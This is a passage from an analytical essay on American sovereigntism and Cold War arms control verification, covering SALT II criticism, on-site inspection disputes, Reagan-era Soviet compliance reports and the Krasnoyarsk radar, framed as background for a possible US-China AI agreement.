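# Republican Arms Control, Foreign Inspectors and American Sovereignty

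## What is sovereigntism, and what would count against it?

Sovereigntism is the view that the United States should refuse international commitments that shift authority from its own constitutional institutions to foreign or international ones. It has been part of American conservatism for about a century and is one of the standard Republican arguments against treaties and international organizations. Arms control, the negotiated limitation of weapons, is in tension with this view. Between 1987 and 1992, two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, signed three agreements that opened American territory to foreign officials: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and the Treaty on Open Skies. Under these agreements, Soviet and later Russian inspectors visited American bases, monitored a missile plant in Utah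 and flew over the country with cameras.

That record matters for any agreement on artificial intelligence between the United States and China, which might need both foreign inspectors and Republican votes. How much the record helps depends on what sovereigntists objected to.

### What critics and adherents say it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the core sense of sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Almost everyone in American politics favors that, and sovereigntists add a claim about what endangers it.

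The historian Jennifer Mittelstadt came across sovereigntism by accident while reading the papers of grassroots right-wing organizations. She found the anti-communism and support for a strong defense that she expected, but also a pervasive hostility to international government, which the groups described as a defense of sovereignty. Speaking on a panel transcribed in The UnPopulist's *What Would the Consequences of the Liberal International Order Collapsing Into Sovereigntist Nation States Be?* (2025), she dated this politics to the 1919 fight over the League of Nations. Opponents of the League argued that it would usurp the Constitution and trample the country's distinct history and culture. Above all, in her account, they feared that it would give non-white and non-Christian peoples a say over Americans. Her fellow panelists were slightly more sympathetic to the tradition. Francis Fukuyama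 thought Americans had a fair point when they resented criticism from bodies full of undemocratic governments. Daniel Drezner noted that presidents, beginning with the Korean War, had gone to the UN Security Council to bypass Congress.

In *A New Word for Trump's Foreign Policy* (The Dispatch, 2025), Jonah Goldberg, a conservative critic of Donald Trump, prefers to call sovereigntism a long-standing sentiment, less organized than a movement. He also distinguishes it from isolationism. His best illustration is John Bolton, George W. Bush's ambassador to the UN, who wants America to be assertive abroad with as few constraints as possible.

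The most influential critical account is older. Spiro (2000), in *The New Sovereigntists*, described a group of well-credentialed lawyers and think-tank scholars who did not oppose engagement with the world but wanted to pick and choose among its rules, which he called "international law a la carte". He found three lines of attack in their work:

- The content of the new international law is vague, and it intrudes on domestic affairs. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, asked whether a human rights covenant's ban on discrimination by "status" might one day cover weight or beauty.
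- The process that makes the law is unaccountable, and the results are unenforceable. International officials face no American voters, and brazen violators sign human rights treaties at no cost to themselves.
- The United States can opt out. It has the power to do so, it has the legal right, and where a treaty offends the Constitution it has a duty.

Spiro thought all three complaints were wrong, and he was writing mainly about human rights, war crimes and the environment. They apply unevenly to a missile treaty between two governments. Vagueness is hardly a problem when the text counts missiles, and no international legislature is involved. But the complaint about enforcement fits the Soviet case closely. Spiro himself traced it to the Cold War worry that America would keep its word while its enemy cheated. Placing an inspector at the enemy's missile base partly addresses that worry, so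 one sovereigntist argument can favor inspection while another opposes it.

Sovereigntism also became a developed legal doctrine only after the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988. By Spiro's account, the school began with a law review article in 1997. The preference for national sovereignty over multilateral institutions is older, and Dueck notes in *The Future of Conservative Foreign Policy* that Barry Goldwater and William F. Buckley, leaders of the early Cold War right, held it. But reading the later doctrine into the 1988 votes would create a false contradiction.

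Adherents describe their position more narrowly than critics do. At the event published as *Redefining Sovereignty* (Dunlop, Judd and colleagues, 2007), the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin described sovereignty as simply a way to organize the world without a world government. The event opened with a reading from a speech that Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave to the UN Security Council on January 20, 2000 (dated in the Jesse Helms Center's *United Nations Reform*). Helms told the Council that Americans would never accept the UN as the central authority of a new order of global laws. CBS News' *At U.N., Helms Softens Tone* highlighted his warning that if the UN tried to impose its authority without consent, it would invite eventual American withdrawal. Yet he listed weapons inspections, along with peacekeeping and humanitarian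 relief, among the important services he wanted the UN to provide.

It is easy to read too much into that line. The fuller text of Helms (2000), *Address to the United Nations Security Council*, shows that he was praising inspections of other countries. He complained that the Council had let Saddam Hussein repeatedly expel inspection teams from Iraq, but he had fought the INF Treaty, which brought inspectors to the United States. His account of treaties is more useful. He said that the Senate "did not cede one syllable of American sovereignty" by ratifying the UN Charter, because a ratified treaty becomes ordinary domestic law, which Congress can override and which always ranks below the Constitution.

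Helms's critics make a very similar argument. Patrick (2025), in *Trump's Distorted View of Sovereignty and American Exceptionalism*, argues that joining an agreement is itself an exercise of sovereignty, since elected officials do it voluntarily. Helms and Patrick agree on that narrow point, but they disagree about how often the national interest calls for joining and whether international bodies, once created, stay within the powers that states gave them.

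### Three things called sovereignty

Rabkin's *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* recounts that in 1994 the president of the American Society of International Law urged polite society to banish the word "sovereignty" because it covers so much. Stewart Patrick addressed this problem in *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) by dividing sovereignty into authority (the exclusive right to make rules), autonomy (the freedom to decide independently) and influence (the capacity to get results). He argued that the United States often trades some autonomy for influence but almost never gives up authority. A 2018 review in American Greatness presented this as advice to sovereigntists to worry less about the supremacy of the Constitution.

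A slightly different division works better for foreign inspectors. People use "sovereignty" to mean the freedom to set policy (Patrick's autonomy), the supremacy of the Constitution (his authority), or control over who enters the country's territory and premises. Patrick has no separate category for the third meaning, but it resembles a state's ability to guard against foreign intrusions, a category that Drezner, on the UnPopulist panel, took from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Control over entry has a long history in this debate. In 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, attacked the League partly because it might interfere with the power to decide who comes into the United States, though he was referring to immigrants rather than inspectors.

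An inspector directly affects the host's control over entry, since he stands on a base or in a factory that the host would normally close to him. He affects policy less than it seems, because a limit on missiles constrains policy whether or not anyone checks it, and the inspector only makes a breach harder to hide. Still, some people count the visit as a loss of policy freedom. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Patrick lists "intrusive global inspection regimes" among the things that critics think erode domestic autonomy, and he gives the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban, as the example.

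Constitutional objections are a harder case. An inspector who counts missiles and reports home makes no rules for Americans, but Spiro records two constitutional arguments against the Chemical Weapons Convention that bear on inspectors. Robert Bork, a former judge, held that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. John Yoo, a law professor, held that it broke the rule that the executive branch, not an international body, appoints executive officers. Neither argument obviously applies only to international bodies. Bork's depends on whose premises the inspector searches, so it could also apply to a two-state treaty that opened a private company's plant. Yoo's might apply to an inspector appointed by Moscow if checking a factory counts as exercising American executive power, which is doubtful. Anyone who holds that sovereignty objections never applied to the Soviet treaties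 has to explain why these two would not have.

### How the Senate consents and how inspectors check

The Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 67 must agree and 34 can block, so a treaty normally needs substantial support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the steps. The president submits the treaty, and it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse at the end of a Congress and can wait for years. The full Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, the text by which it gives its consent. Senators can add reservations, understandings and other conditions to the resolution by simple majority, and the two-thirds vote then covers the resolution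 with those conditions. Ratification itself is up to the president, who may still decline after the Senate has consented, as Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview published by the U.S. Senate.

Under this procedure, a committee chairman can stop a treaty for reasons that have nothing to do with its content, which makes his motives harder to judge. In April 2000 Helms announced that his committee would not consider any new arms control agreement from Bill Clinton's last months in office. The Washington File's *Helms Statement on U.S.-Russia Arms Agreements* (2000) quotes him objecting to "last minute" measures by an outgoing administration. Helms was a sovereigntist blocking a treaty with Russia, but the reason he gave was timing. Conditions are good evidence of motives, because senators use them to write down what worries them. Lodge had asked for fourteen on the League, including one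 that made the United States the sole judge of its own internal affairs. Helms thought Woodrow Wilson could have had his League if he had accepted them.

Verification means checking whether the other side keeps the agreement. The older method relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, so no one has to enter the other state. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, of 1972, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's technical means and not to hide things from them deliberately. Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite photographs. Listening posts pick up telemetry, the data that a missile radios during a test flight, and analysts use it to estimate how much the missile can carry. But satellites cannot see inside a missile to show how many warheads it holds.

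On-site inspection fills some of that gap by sending inspectors from the other party, or from an international body, to a place that the treaty covers. A quota inspection is a short-notice visit to a declared site, and each party is allowed a fixed number a year. In portal monitoring, resident foreign inspectors keep a permanent watch at a factory's gates to check what leaves. Managed access rules let the host shroud or withhold sensitive items while still showing that it complies. Unlike satellites, inspectors need the host's permission to enter, so control over entry became an issue in arms control only when technical means stopped being enough.

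### Two versions of the counterexample

People who cite Reagan's treaties as evidence against sovereigntism may be making either of two claims. The stronger claim is that politicians who objected to foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds set those objections aside, perhaps because the security gain was large or because they trusted the president who asked. If so, sovereigntists can be won over on foreign access. The weaker claim is that their objections never applied to a reciprocal treaty between two states. That would leave their doctrine intact and show only what it doesn't cover, and the main lesson for a negotiator would be to keep international bodies out of the design.

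Adherents' own words give the weak version some support. Helms targeted the UN and the International Criminal Court. Trump, in a UN speech quoted by The American Interest, promised never to surrender sovereignty to a "global bureaucracy", and the Council on Foreign Relations describes Bolton as opposed to multilateral treaties, particularly on arms control. Other statements go further. *The Sovereignty Wars* quotes Trump, as a candidate in 2016, ruling out "any agreement that reduces our ability to control our own affairs", which on its face covers a treaty with one other country. Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, included political-military affairs among the fields where "Globalists" were advancing, and counted lost flexibility in foreign policy among the harms. Goldberg's evidence for a "sovereigntist streak" in Reagan is Reagan's opposition to giving up the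 Panama Canal, which was the subject of a deal between two states. This shows that a treaty with a single partner could set off the objection, but it doesn't show how Reagan felt about reciprocal access, because the deal gave no matching right in return.

A third possibility is that nobody changed their mind, because conservative internationalists secured approval of the treaties and conservative nationalists voted no. That would refute the strong version without proving the weak one. Dueck distinguishes nationalists, who stress sovereignty, from internationalists, who stress engagement abroad, but allows that the two emphases have at times been compatible.

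The best evidence for the strong version would be a named senator who objected to foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds and later voted to admit them, ideally saying that the treaty's benefits justified the loss of sovereignty. A senator who first secured conditions on what inspectors could see would be an intermediate case, since the conditions may have met the objection rather than outweighed it. The best evidence for the weak version would be a senator who accepted Soviet inspectors but rejected similar access for an international body, giving sovereignty as the reason. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the Chemical Weapons Convention applied to many private firms as well as creating an international inspectorate. If opponents of the two-state treaties complained of lost sovereignty, at least some people thought the objection applied to such treaties. If even the fiercest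 opponents talked only about Soviet cheating and American secrets, that would support the weak version. Silence from supporters proves little, since a politician who has set aside an objection has no reason to mention it.

The vote totals cannot settle this, but they help identify which treaties to examine. The table covers the main treaties in the argument, including several that Republicans later resisted.

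| Treaty | Signed | President | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | June 18, 1979 | Jimmy Carter | No vote |
| INF Treaty | December 8, 1987 | Ronald Reagan | Approved 93–5, May 27, 1988 |
| START I | July 31, 1991 | George H. W. Bush | Approved 93–6, October 1, 1992 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | March 24, 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Approved August 6, 1993 |
| START II | January 3, 1993 | George H. W. Bush | Approved 87–4, January 26, 1996 |
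| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 13, 1993 | George H. W. Bush | Approved 74–26, April 24, 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | Bill Clinton | Rejected 48–51, October 13, 1999 |
| New START | April 8, 2010 | Barack Obama | Approved 71–26, December 22, 2010 |

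## Why did hawks call SALT II unverifiable?

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979, after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and American hawks called it unverifiable, meaning that the United States could not be sure of catching the Soviet Union if it cheated. Washington had been asking for inspectors since the 1940s, and Moscow had usually refused, calling them spies.

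### Three inspections or seven

*The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the dispute over verification to 1946. The United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up any nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. The Soviet fear was partly reasonable, since information that proves compliance can also help an enemy aim its missiles. When Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each side let the other photograph it from the air, American bomber planners badly needed better target data.

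In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the dispute came down to how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit a fixed number of suspicious sites each year. In August 1960, according to Time magazine's chronology of the talks, Moscow offered three inspections, while the Americans wanted 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

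Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev revived the offer in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. He also offered to accept reasonable safeguards against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Washington came down to seven in February 1963, and SIPRI reports that it had an undisclosed fallback of six. Khrushchev would not go above three. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that by July he would permit none. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

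In the first round of SALT, too, American negotiators asked for on-site inspection of missiles, among other things. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger settled for the 1972 promise not to interfere with national technical means of verification, according to *The Key SALT Issue*, a 1979 press article.

### What SALT II limited

SALT II kept that arrangement and relied on it more heavily. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the treaty limited each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Within that limit, no more than 1,200 launchers could hold missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), and no more than 820 of those could be on land. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 systems, while the United States was already below the overall ceiling.

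The treaty counted launchers, which satellites can see. Because satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, the negotiators adopted counting rules. If the Soviet Union had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number the United States had observed in tests. The parties also agreed on figures for particular missiles, such as ten warheads for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19.

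SALT II limited the characteristics of missiles as well as their numbers. Each side could build only one new type of intercontinental missile, and an existing missile counted as new if its key characteristics changed by more than 5 percent. The treaty banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The two sides could negotiate over complaints in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, but it had no power to rule on them.

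### What the critics thought America would miss

Early in 1979 the new Islamic government in Iran closed two CIA listening posts near the Soviet border. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) explains that the posts, working with satellites, had monitored most Soviet missile tests and supplied measurements such as a missile's length, diameter and launch weight. The 5 percent rule depended on those figures. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, cited reports that the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, thought replacing the posts would take five years.

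Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, answered that a new missile takes about a decade to develop and needs 20 to 30 test flights. He found it inconceivable that the Soviet Union could do all this undetected. That is a good answer to the fear of a secret missile, but it does not settle the worry about small changes to a known one. A critic's paper from the period, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, pointed out that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, so a 5 percent change might go undetected.

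Soviet engineers made verification harder by encrypting the telemetry from their test flights. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a 1979 trade press report, gives missile accuracy as an example of data that Soviet negotiators said they could still encode because the treaty did not limit it. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, the general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, called the encryption clause a "Catch 22". One difficulty was that the United States could not complain that encryption was hiding something without indicating which signals it could otherwise read.

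The objection that led most directly to inspectors concerned the number of warheads on each missile. The counting rules worked only if neither side fitted more warheads than its tests had shown, and by Lowenthal's account the Soviet Union had reportedly tested the SS-18 in a way that would let it release 14. The Soviets also had to place some trust in the United States, which had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but said that it had deployed the missile with three. Lowenthal concluded that physical inspection was the only sure way to know how many warheads a missile carried, but that it would probably not be acceptable to Moscow and "perhaps not to the United States either". He saw the same problem at missile factories, where an outsider cannot tell what a plant makes without watching what comes out.

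The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) is the best independent check on these claims. The committee had seen the classified evidence, and its members included the hawks Barry Goldwater and Henry Jackson. It found that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Most of the limits on quality were harder to monitor, but still rated high to moderate, and a few provisions rated only low. The committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its concealment practices, but found that the treaty would, overall, make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it Moscow would be free to hide whatever it liked. Calling the whole treaty unverifiable was therefore an exaggeration, though the word was fair for a few of its provisions.

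### Complaints about the limits themselves

Many of the same critics also objected that the treaty favored Moscow even if Moscow obeyed it. Hawks organized around the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, academics and others from both parties that formed in 1976 to warn of Soviet military power. In a thesis on arms control compliance, Everard argues that the committee's power lay in its ability to marginalize or even silence the case for arms control. "Silence" seems too strong, since Carter's officials argued for the treaty at length throughout 1979, but the committee did put them on the defensive.

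Its leading analyst was Paul Nitze, who had worked on defense policy since the 1940s and had helped to negotiate the first SALT agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a conservative think tank's digest of quotations for and against the treaty, quotes both parts of his case. On the treaty's limits, he calculated that between 1978 and the end of 1985 the number of Soviet warheads would double while the American number rose by half. The Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos would grow tenfold, while the American ability would grow fourfold at best. These figures assume that the Soviet Union complies, so inspection would not have changed them.

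On verification, Nitze told the Senate Intelligence Committee that SALT II's terms were too imprecise to show what it permitted. In an example from the committee's own findings, the United States thought SALT I had blocked the replacement of light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet Union then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos. Preventing this would have required tighter drafting rather than better satellites or inspectors.

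Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, was the hawk the negotiators worried about most. SIPRI names him, with Senators John Glenn and Howard Baker, among those who argued that Soviet encryption and the loss of the Iranian posts together made crucial provisions impossible to verify. He also objected to the balance of forces. In 1972 he had persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union, and in June 1979 he compared accepting a treaty that favored the Soviets to appeasement.

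Complaints about verification and about the treaty's terms overlapped in the case of the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. The treaty did not count it, although critics such as Rowny considered it able to reach the United States. Moscow offered assurances about the aircraft, and critics made this a verification issue by objecting that the assurances rested on trust. But their main grievance was that the treaty should have counted the bomber. Rowny's memoir lists its exclusion and the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles as concessions, and puts verification third.

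Better verification might have won over critics who doubted Soviet compliance, but not those who objected to the treaty's terms. Glenn, a Democrat from Ohio and a former astronaut, told Time that he wanted assurance that the Soviets were living up to the treaty. He considered three reservations to meet his doubts, including one requiring Moscow to give advance notice of its missile tests. Such measures would not have satisfied Nitze or Rowny, who also objected to the heavy missiles and the Backfire bomber that the treaty left in Soviet hands. A third complaint, that treaties lull democracies into neglecting their defenses, had even less to do with verification. Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) traces it to the hearings on the 1963 test ban.

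The arguments that Heritage collected did not include sovereignty. John Lehman, later Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, came closest when he complained that the treaty ruled out promising types of cruise missile. That restricted American policy, but he presented it as a military disadvantage. The omission is weak evidence of what hawks thought about foreign access, because SALT II would not have let any Soviet officials into American bases or factories.

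### The treaty stalls

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by 9 votes to 6 in November 1979, short of the two-thirds needed in the full Senate. In December the Armed Services Committee, which had no formal power over the treaty, adopted a report against it by 10 to 0, with seven members voting "present". Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of that month, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Debate Opens on Mid-Range Missile Treaty* describes the treaty as already under heavy criticism by then. The full Senate never voted on the treaty, so nobody can say whether doubts about verification would have defeated it without the invasion.

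### Adequate or effective

Specialists in 1979 asked whether verification was adequate. They avoided the word "verifiable" because it implied a certainty that no one could have, and they graded their confidence from high to very low. George Seignious, the head of Carter's arms control agency, defined an adequately verifiable treaty as one under which the United States could detect any violation that posed a significant military risk. Carter added that detection would come in time to respond "fully and effectively". A few hidden missiles might go undetected under this standard, but not enough to pose a significant military risk.

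The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, calls the new standard more stringent and says it emphasized on-site inspection. The two definitions were closer than the rhetoric suggested, since Carter had already promised timely detection of anything militarily significant. The real disagreement was over the assumptions behind the older standard. Dewey says these included that the mere chance of detection would deter cheating, that small violations would not matter, and that the Standing Consultative Commission would settle complaints. He thinks events had refuted them all, and cites the Krasnoyarsk radar, a Siberian installation that Washington said violated an earlier treaty. He also argues that detecting a violation was of little use if the West did nothing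 in response.

Reagan's desire for deep cuts was a further reason for a stricter test. Lowenthal noted that the smaller the permitted forces, the fewer hidden missiles it takes to upset the balance. A level of doubt that was tolerable under SALT II's high ceilings might be too much under a treaty that cut warheads by a third.

Nancy Gallagher argues in a 1999 history of the test-ban negotiations that no technical finding can settle how much doubt is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes her argument as saying that scientists can measure the limits of instruments, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. The inspection numbers discussed in 1963 fit this argument well. The United States maintained that the number of inspections was a technical question, yet its demand fell from 20 to seven, and a growing number of American experts thought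 the Soviet figure of three would be enough to deter cheating. Better instruments explain only part of that change.

Opponents can also make use of real uncertainty. In 1959 and 1960, American critics of a test ban suggested that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but how well the method would work in practice depended on unsettled questions of geology and engineering. Opponents assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

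Gallagher's point means that calling a treaty "unverifiable" combines a fact about monitoring instruments with a judgment about the adversary, and that judgment can change even if the instruments don't. The hawks could still have been sincere, because someone who believes that Moscow signs treaties in order to break them has good reason to tolerate less doubt than someone who thinks both sides want the treaty to last.

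### Were the demands made to be refused?

A harsher view is that Washington demanded inspectors because it expected a refusal. SIPRI reports that a historian called this "onus-shifting", because the aim was to make the other side take the blame for failure. The best evidence comes from Gerard Smith, Nixon's chief negotiator at the first SALT talks. Smith wrote that Nixon told the delegation to bring up on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on MIRVs, and that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept this condition. Kennedy used similar reasoning in 1962, when he considered backing a British test-ban plan with fewer inspections because he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it and take the blame.

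Some also doubted that Americans would accept the same treatment. When a senator suggested that the United States would not want communists in its defense plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that Lockheed might not enjoy having "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works", the company's workshop for secret aircraft. Colby was worried about secrets and did not claim that Soviet inspectors would diminish American sovereignty.

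The record of the test-ban talks is hard to reconcile with the general charge that Washington demanded inspections in order to be refused. A government that wants a refusal has no reason to keep reducing the number of inspections it demands, or to prepare a lower figure in secret. In April 1963, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of the time, Washington and London offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years. That is slightly more than four a year, close to the Soviet figure of three. SIPRI concludes that some of the American demands were posturing, that nobody can measure how much, and that there was still an underlying, honest disagreement about the need for inspectors.

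The cases of Kennedy and Nixon reveal little about the hawks of 1979, however. None of the critics whom Heritage quoted that year asked for inspectors. The charge fits them better after 1981, when Nitze, Rowny and several others who had taken a hard line on verification joined the Reagan administration. Rowny recalls that Reagan would accept only verifiable agreements, while the Soviets habitually ruled out any on-site inspection. Together those positions would rule out most treaties whether the American demand was sincere or meant to prevent agreement, so only a Soviet change of mind could show which it was. When Moscow accepted inspectors for a missile treaty in 1987, the administration scaled back its own proposal but still signed a treaty that included them. This suggests that the demand was not a sham, although Washington had asked for more access than it was comfortable granting in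 return.

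## How did disputes over Soviet cheating shape the demand for inspection?

The hawks doubted verification because they believed Moscow cheated. From January 1984, the Reagan administration presented its evidence for this in official reports to Congress. The reports strengthened the case for inspectors, but they also gave conservatives reason to think inspectors would change little. In the best-documented case, American satellites had found the violation without inspectors, and Washington had then done almost nothing.

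### How Congress came to ask for reports

Concern about Soviet behavior in 1982 led Reagan to set up a senior committee on verification and compliance under his national security adviser. Congress then required the president, in the 1984 authorization for the government's arms control agency, to report on Soviet "compliance or noncompliance" with existing agreements. Reagan sent the first such report on January 23, 1984, with a message and fact sheet that the Reagan Library (1984) reproduces.

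Amendments to the next year's defense bill called for further reports. In 1985 Congress passed two laws, one concerning adherence to arms control agreements and the other requiring a report on Soviet compliance; both are listed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. By late 1987 Reagan had issued five reports in four years.

### Seven charges and four grades of certainty

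The first report covered seven matters. The fact sheet gives a finding on each.

| Matter | Agreement | Finding in January 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and toxin weapons | Biological Weapons Convention; 1925 Geneva Protocol | Repeated violation |
| Too little notice of a 1981 military exercise | Helsinki Final Act | Violation |
| Encrypted data from missile tests | SALT II | Violation |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Almost certain violation |
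| SS-X-25, a suspected second new missile | SALT II | Probable violation |
| SS-16 missiles, which SALT II banned | SALT II | Probable violation |
| Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Likely violation |

The administration did not explain in the fact sheet how "probable" differed from "likely", but it admitted that the evidence on the two missiles and the nuclear tests was ambiguous.

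It also separated legal obligations from political commitments, a distinction that weakens the list somewhat. Only the biological weapons and radar charges concerned treaties in force. The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment, and the United States had ratified neither the test treaty nor SALT II, and had announced in 1981 that it would never ratify the latter. The administration argued that Moscow had been legally bound until then not to defeat SALT II's purpose, and had afterwards broken a promise to abide by the treaty as long as the United States did.

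The dispute over the SS-X-25 missile shows how an accusation of Soviet cheating could depend on thin data. Moscow had declared the SS-X-24 as the one new type of missile that SALT II allowed it, and it denied that the SS-X-25 was new. The administration thought the SS-X-25 probably was new, and added that if it was not, it broke another rule. The warhead on an existing single-warhead missile had to make up at least half the weight the missile could carry, so that nobody could quickly refit the missile with several warheads. The evidence for this second charge came from the one test for which data were available.

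Inspectors would have helped with some of these charges more than others. Instruments at the Soviet test site could have reduced the uncertainty about the size of explosions, and Washington was already seeking better verification for that treaty. The two governments signed a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force. A visit to Plesetsk, where the administration suspected that the Soviets had deployed SS-16s, might have settled that charge. But Washington could tell without inspectors that Moscow had announced an exercise improperly or scrambled its test signals.

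Moscow replied with accusations of its own. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had given the Americans a note alleging American non-compliance (Hansard, 1984). A year later, Reagan told Congress that the Soviets had neither explained themselves satisfactorily nor taken sufficient corrective action (Reagan Library, 1985). When a longer report with nine charges followed in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed it as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*).

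### A quarter century of Soviet practice

The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan panel of outside advisers, had meanwhile spent a year on a broader review, looking for long-term patterns in Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983. It judged that conduct against unilateral promises and policy statements as well as treaties. In December 1983 it told Reagan that the Soviet Union had sought "military advantage through selective disregard" for its arms control duties.

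Reagan kept the study for ten months. Time's *A report on arms infractions* suggested that he delayed because the study was hawkish and he had softened his language about Moscow during the election campaign. Congress required him to hand it over, and he did so in October 1984. In his covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), he warned that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the study's methods or conclusions. The classified version went only to the two intelligence committees, so the public had a summary without most of the evidence.

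The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control, called the findings "largely stale claims". Time agreed about at least one of them, a complaint that Soviet aircraft carriers had passed through the Turkish straits in violation of a 1936 convention that the United States had never signed. A longer list of complaints does not necessarily make a stronger case, because people who set out to find a pattern will be tempted to include doubtful items that fit it.

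The study nevertheless gained official standing. In a later directive, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan counted it among four reports he had given Congress and wrote that together they showed a "continuing pattern" of Soviet violations. He did not repeat the 1984 warning in that passage. A pattern of violations was a political argument against any future treaty with Moscow, however well drafted.

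### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The strongest charge of Soviet cheating concerned a radar. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only one small site for shooting down incoming missiles. To stop either side from preparing a nationwide defense, it also allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This rule covered large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A powerful radar deep inland might also guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, a country that already had them would have a head start if it abandoned the treaty.

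In 1983 American satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Satellite pictures could establish that it stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty exempted radars for space tracking and verification from its rules on location and direction, so the dispute depended on the radar's purpose. American officials could not prove that purpose from a photograph of an unfinished building. They had to infer it from the radar's siting, orientation and capability, which probably explains why they wrote "almost certainly" in January 1984.

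In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the radar site. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger 1987), a talk published by the Heritage Foundation, where Robin Ranger was a resident scholar, gives the fullest conservative account. Ranger called the visit an unprecedented though partial on-site inspection and said it confirmed what satellites had already shown. By then the administration was calling the radar a violation outright. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 that the radar was a violation and that Moscow should dismantle it, and the House had agreed with no votes against.

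Ranger also claimed that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had admitted the violation by halting construction in October 1987. The halt was not itself an admission, since Gorbachev may have wanted only to remove an irritant. The admission came in October 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and the government promised to take it down.

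The hawks had been right about Krasnoyarsk, but the case is less helpful as an argument for inspectors, because satellites found the radar and a visit by Americans four years later added little. The Soviet admission also did not prove the more alarming theory that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defense, since an early-warning radar in the wrong place would break the treaty whatever its builders intended.

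### Yellow rain

Part of the first charge on the list was much weaker, although the administration expressed no doubt about it. The charge was that the Soviet Union had been involved in making, transferring and using toxins and other lethal chemical agents in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a sticky yellow substance, which became known as yellow rain, and American officials believed it contained fungal poisons.

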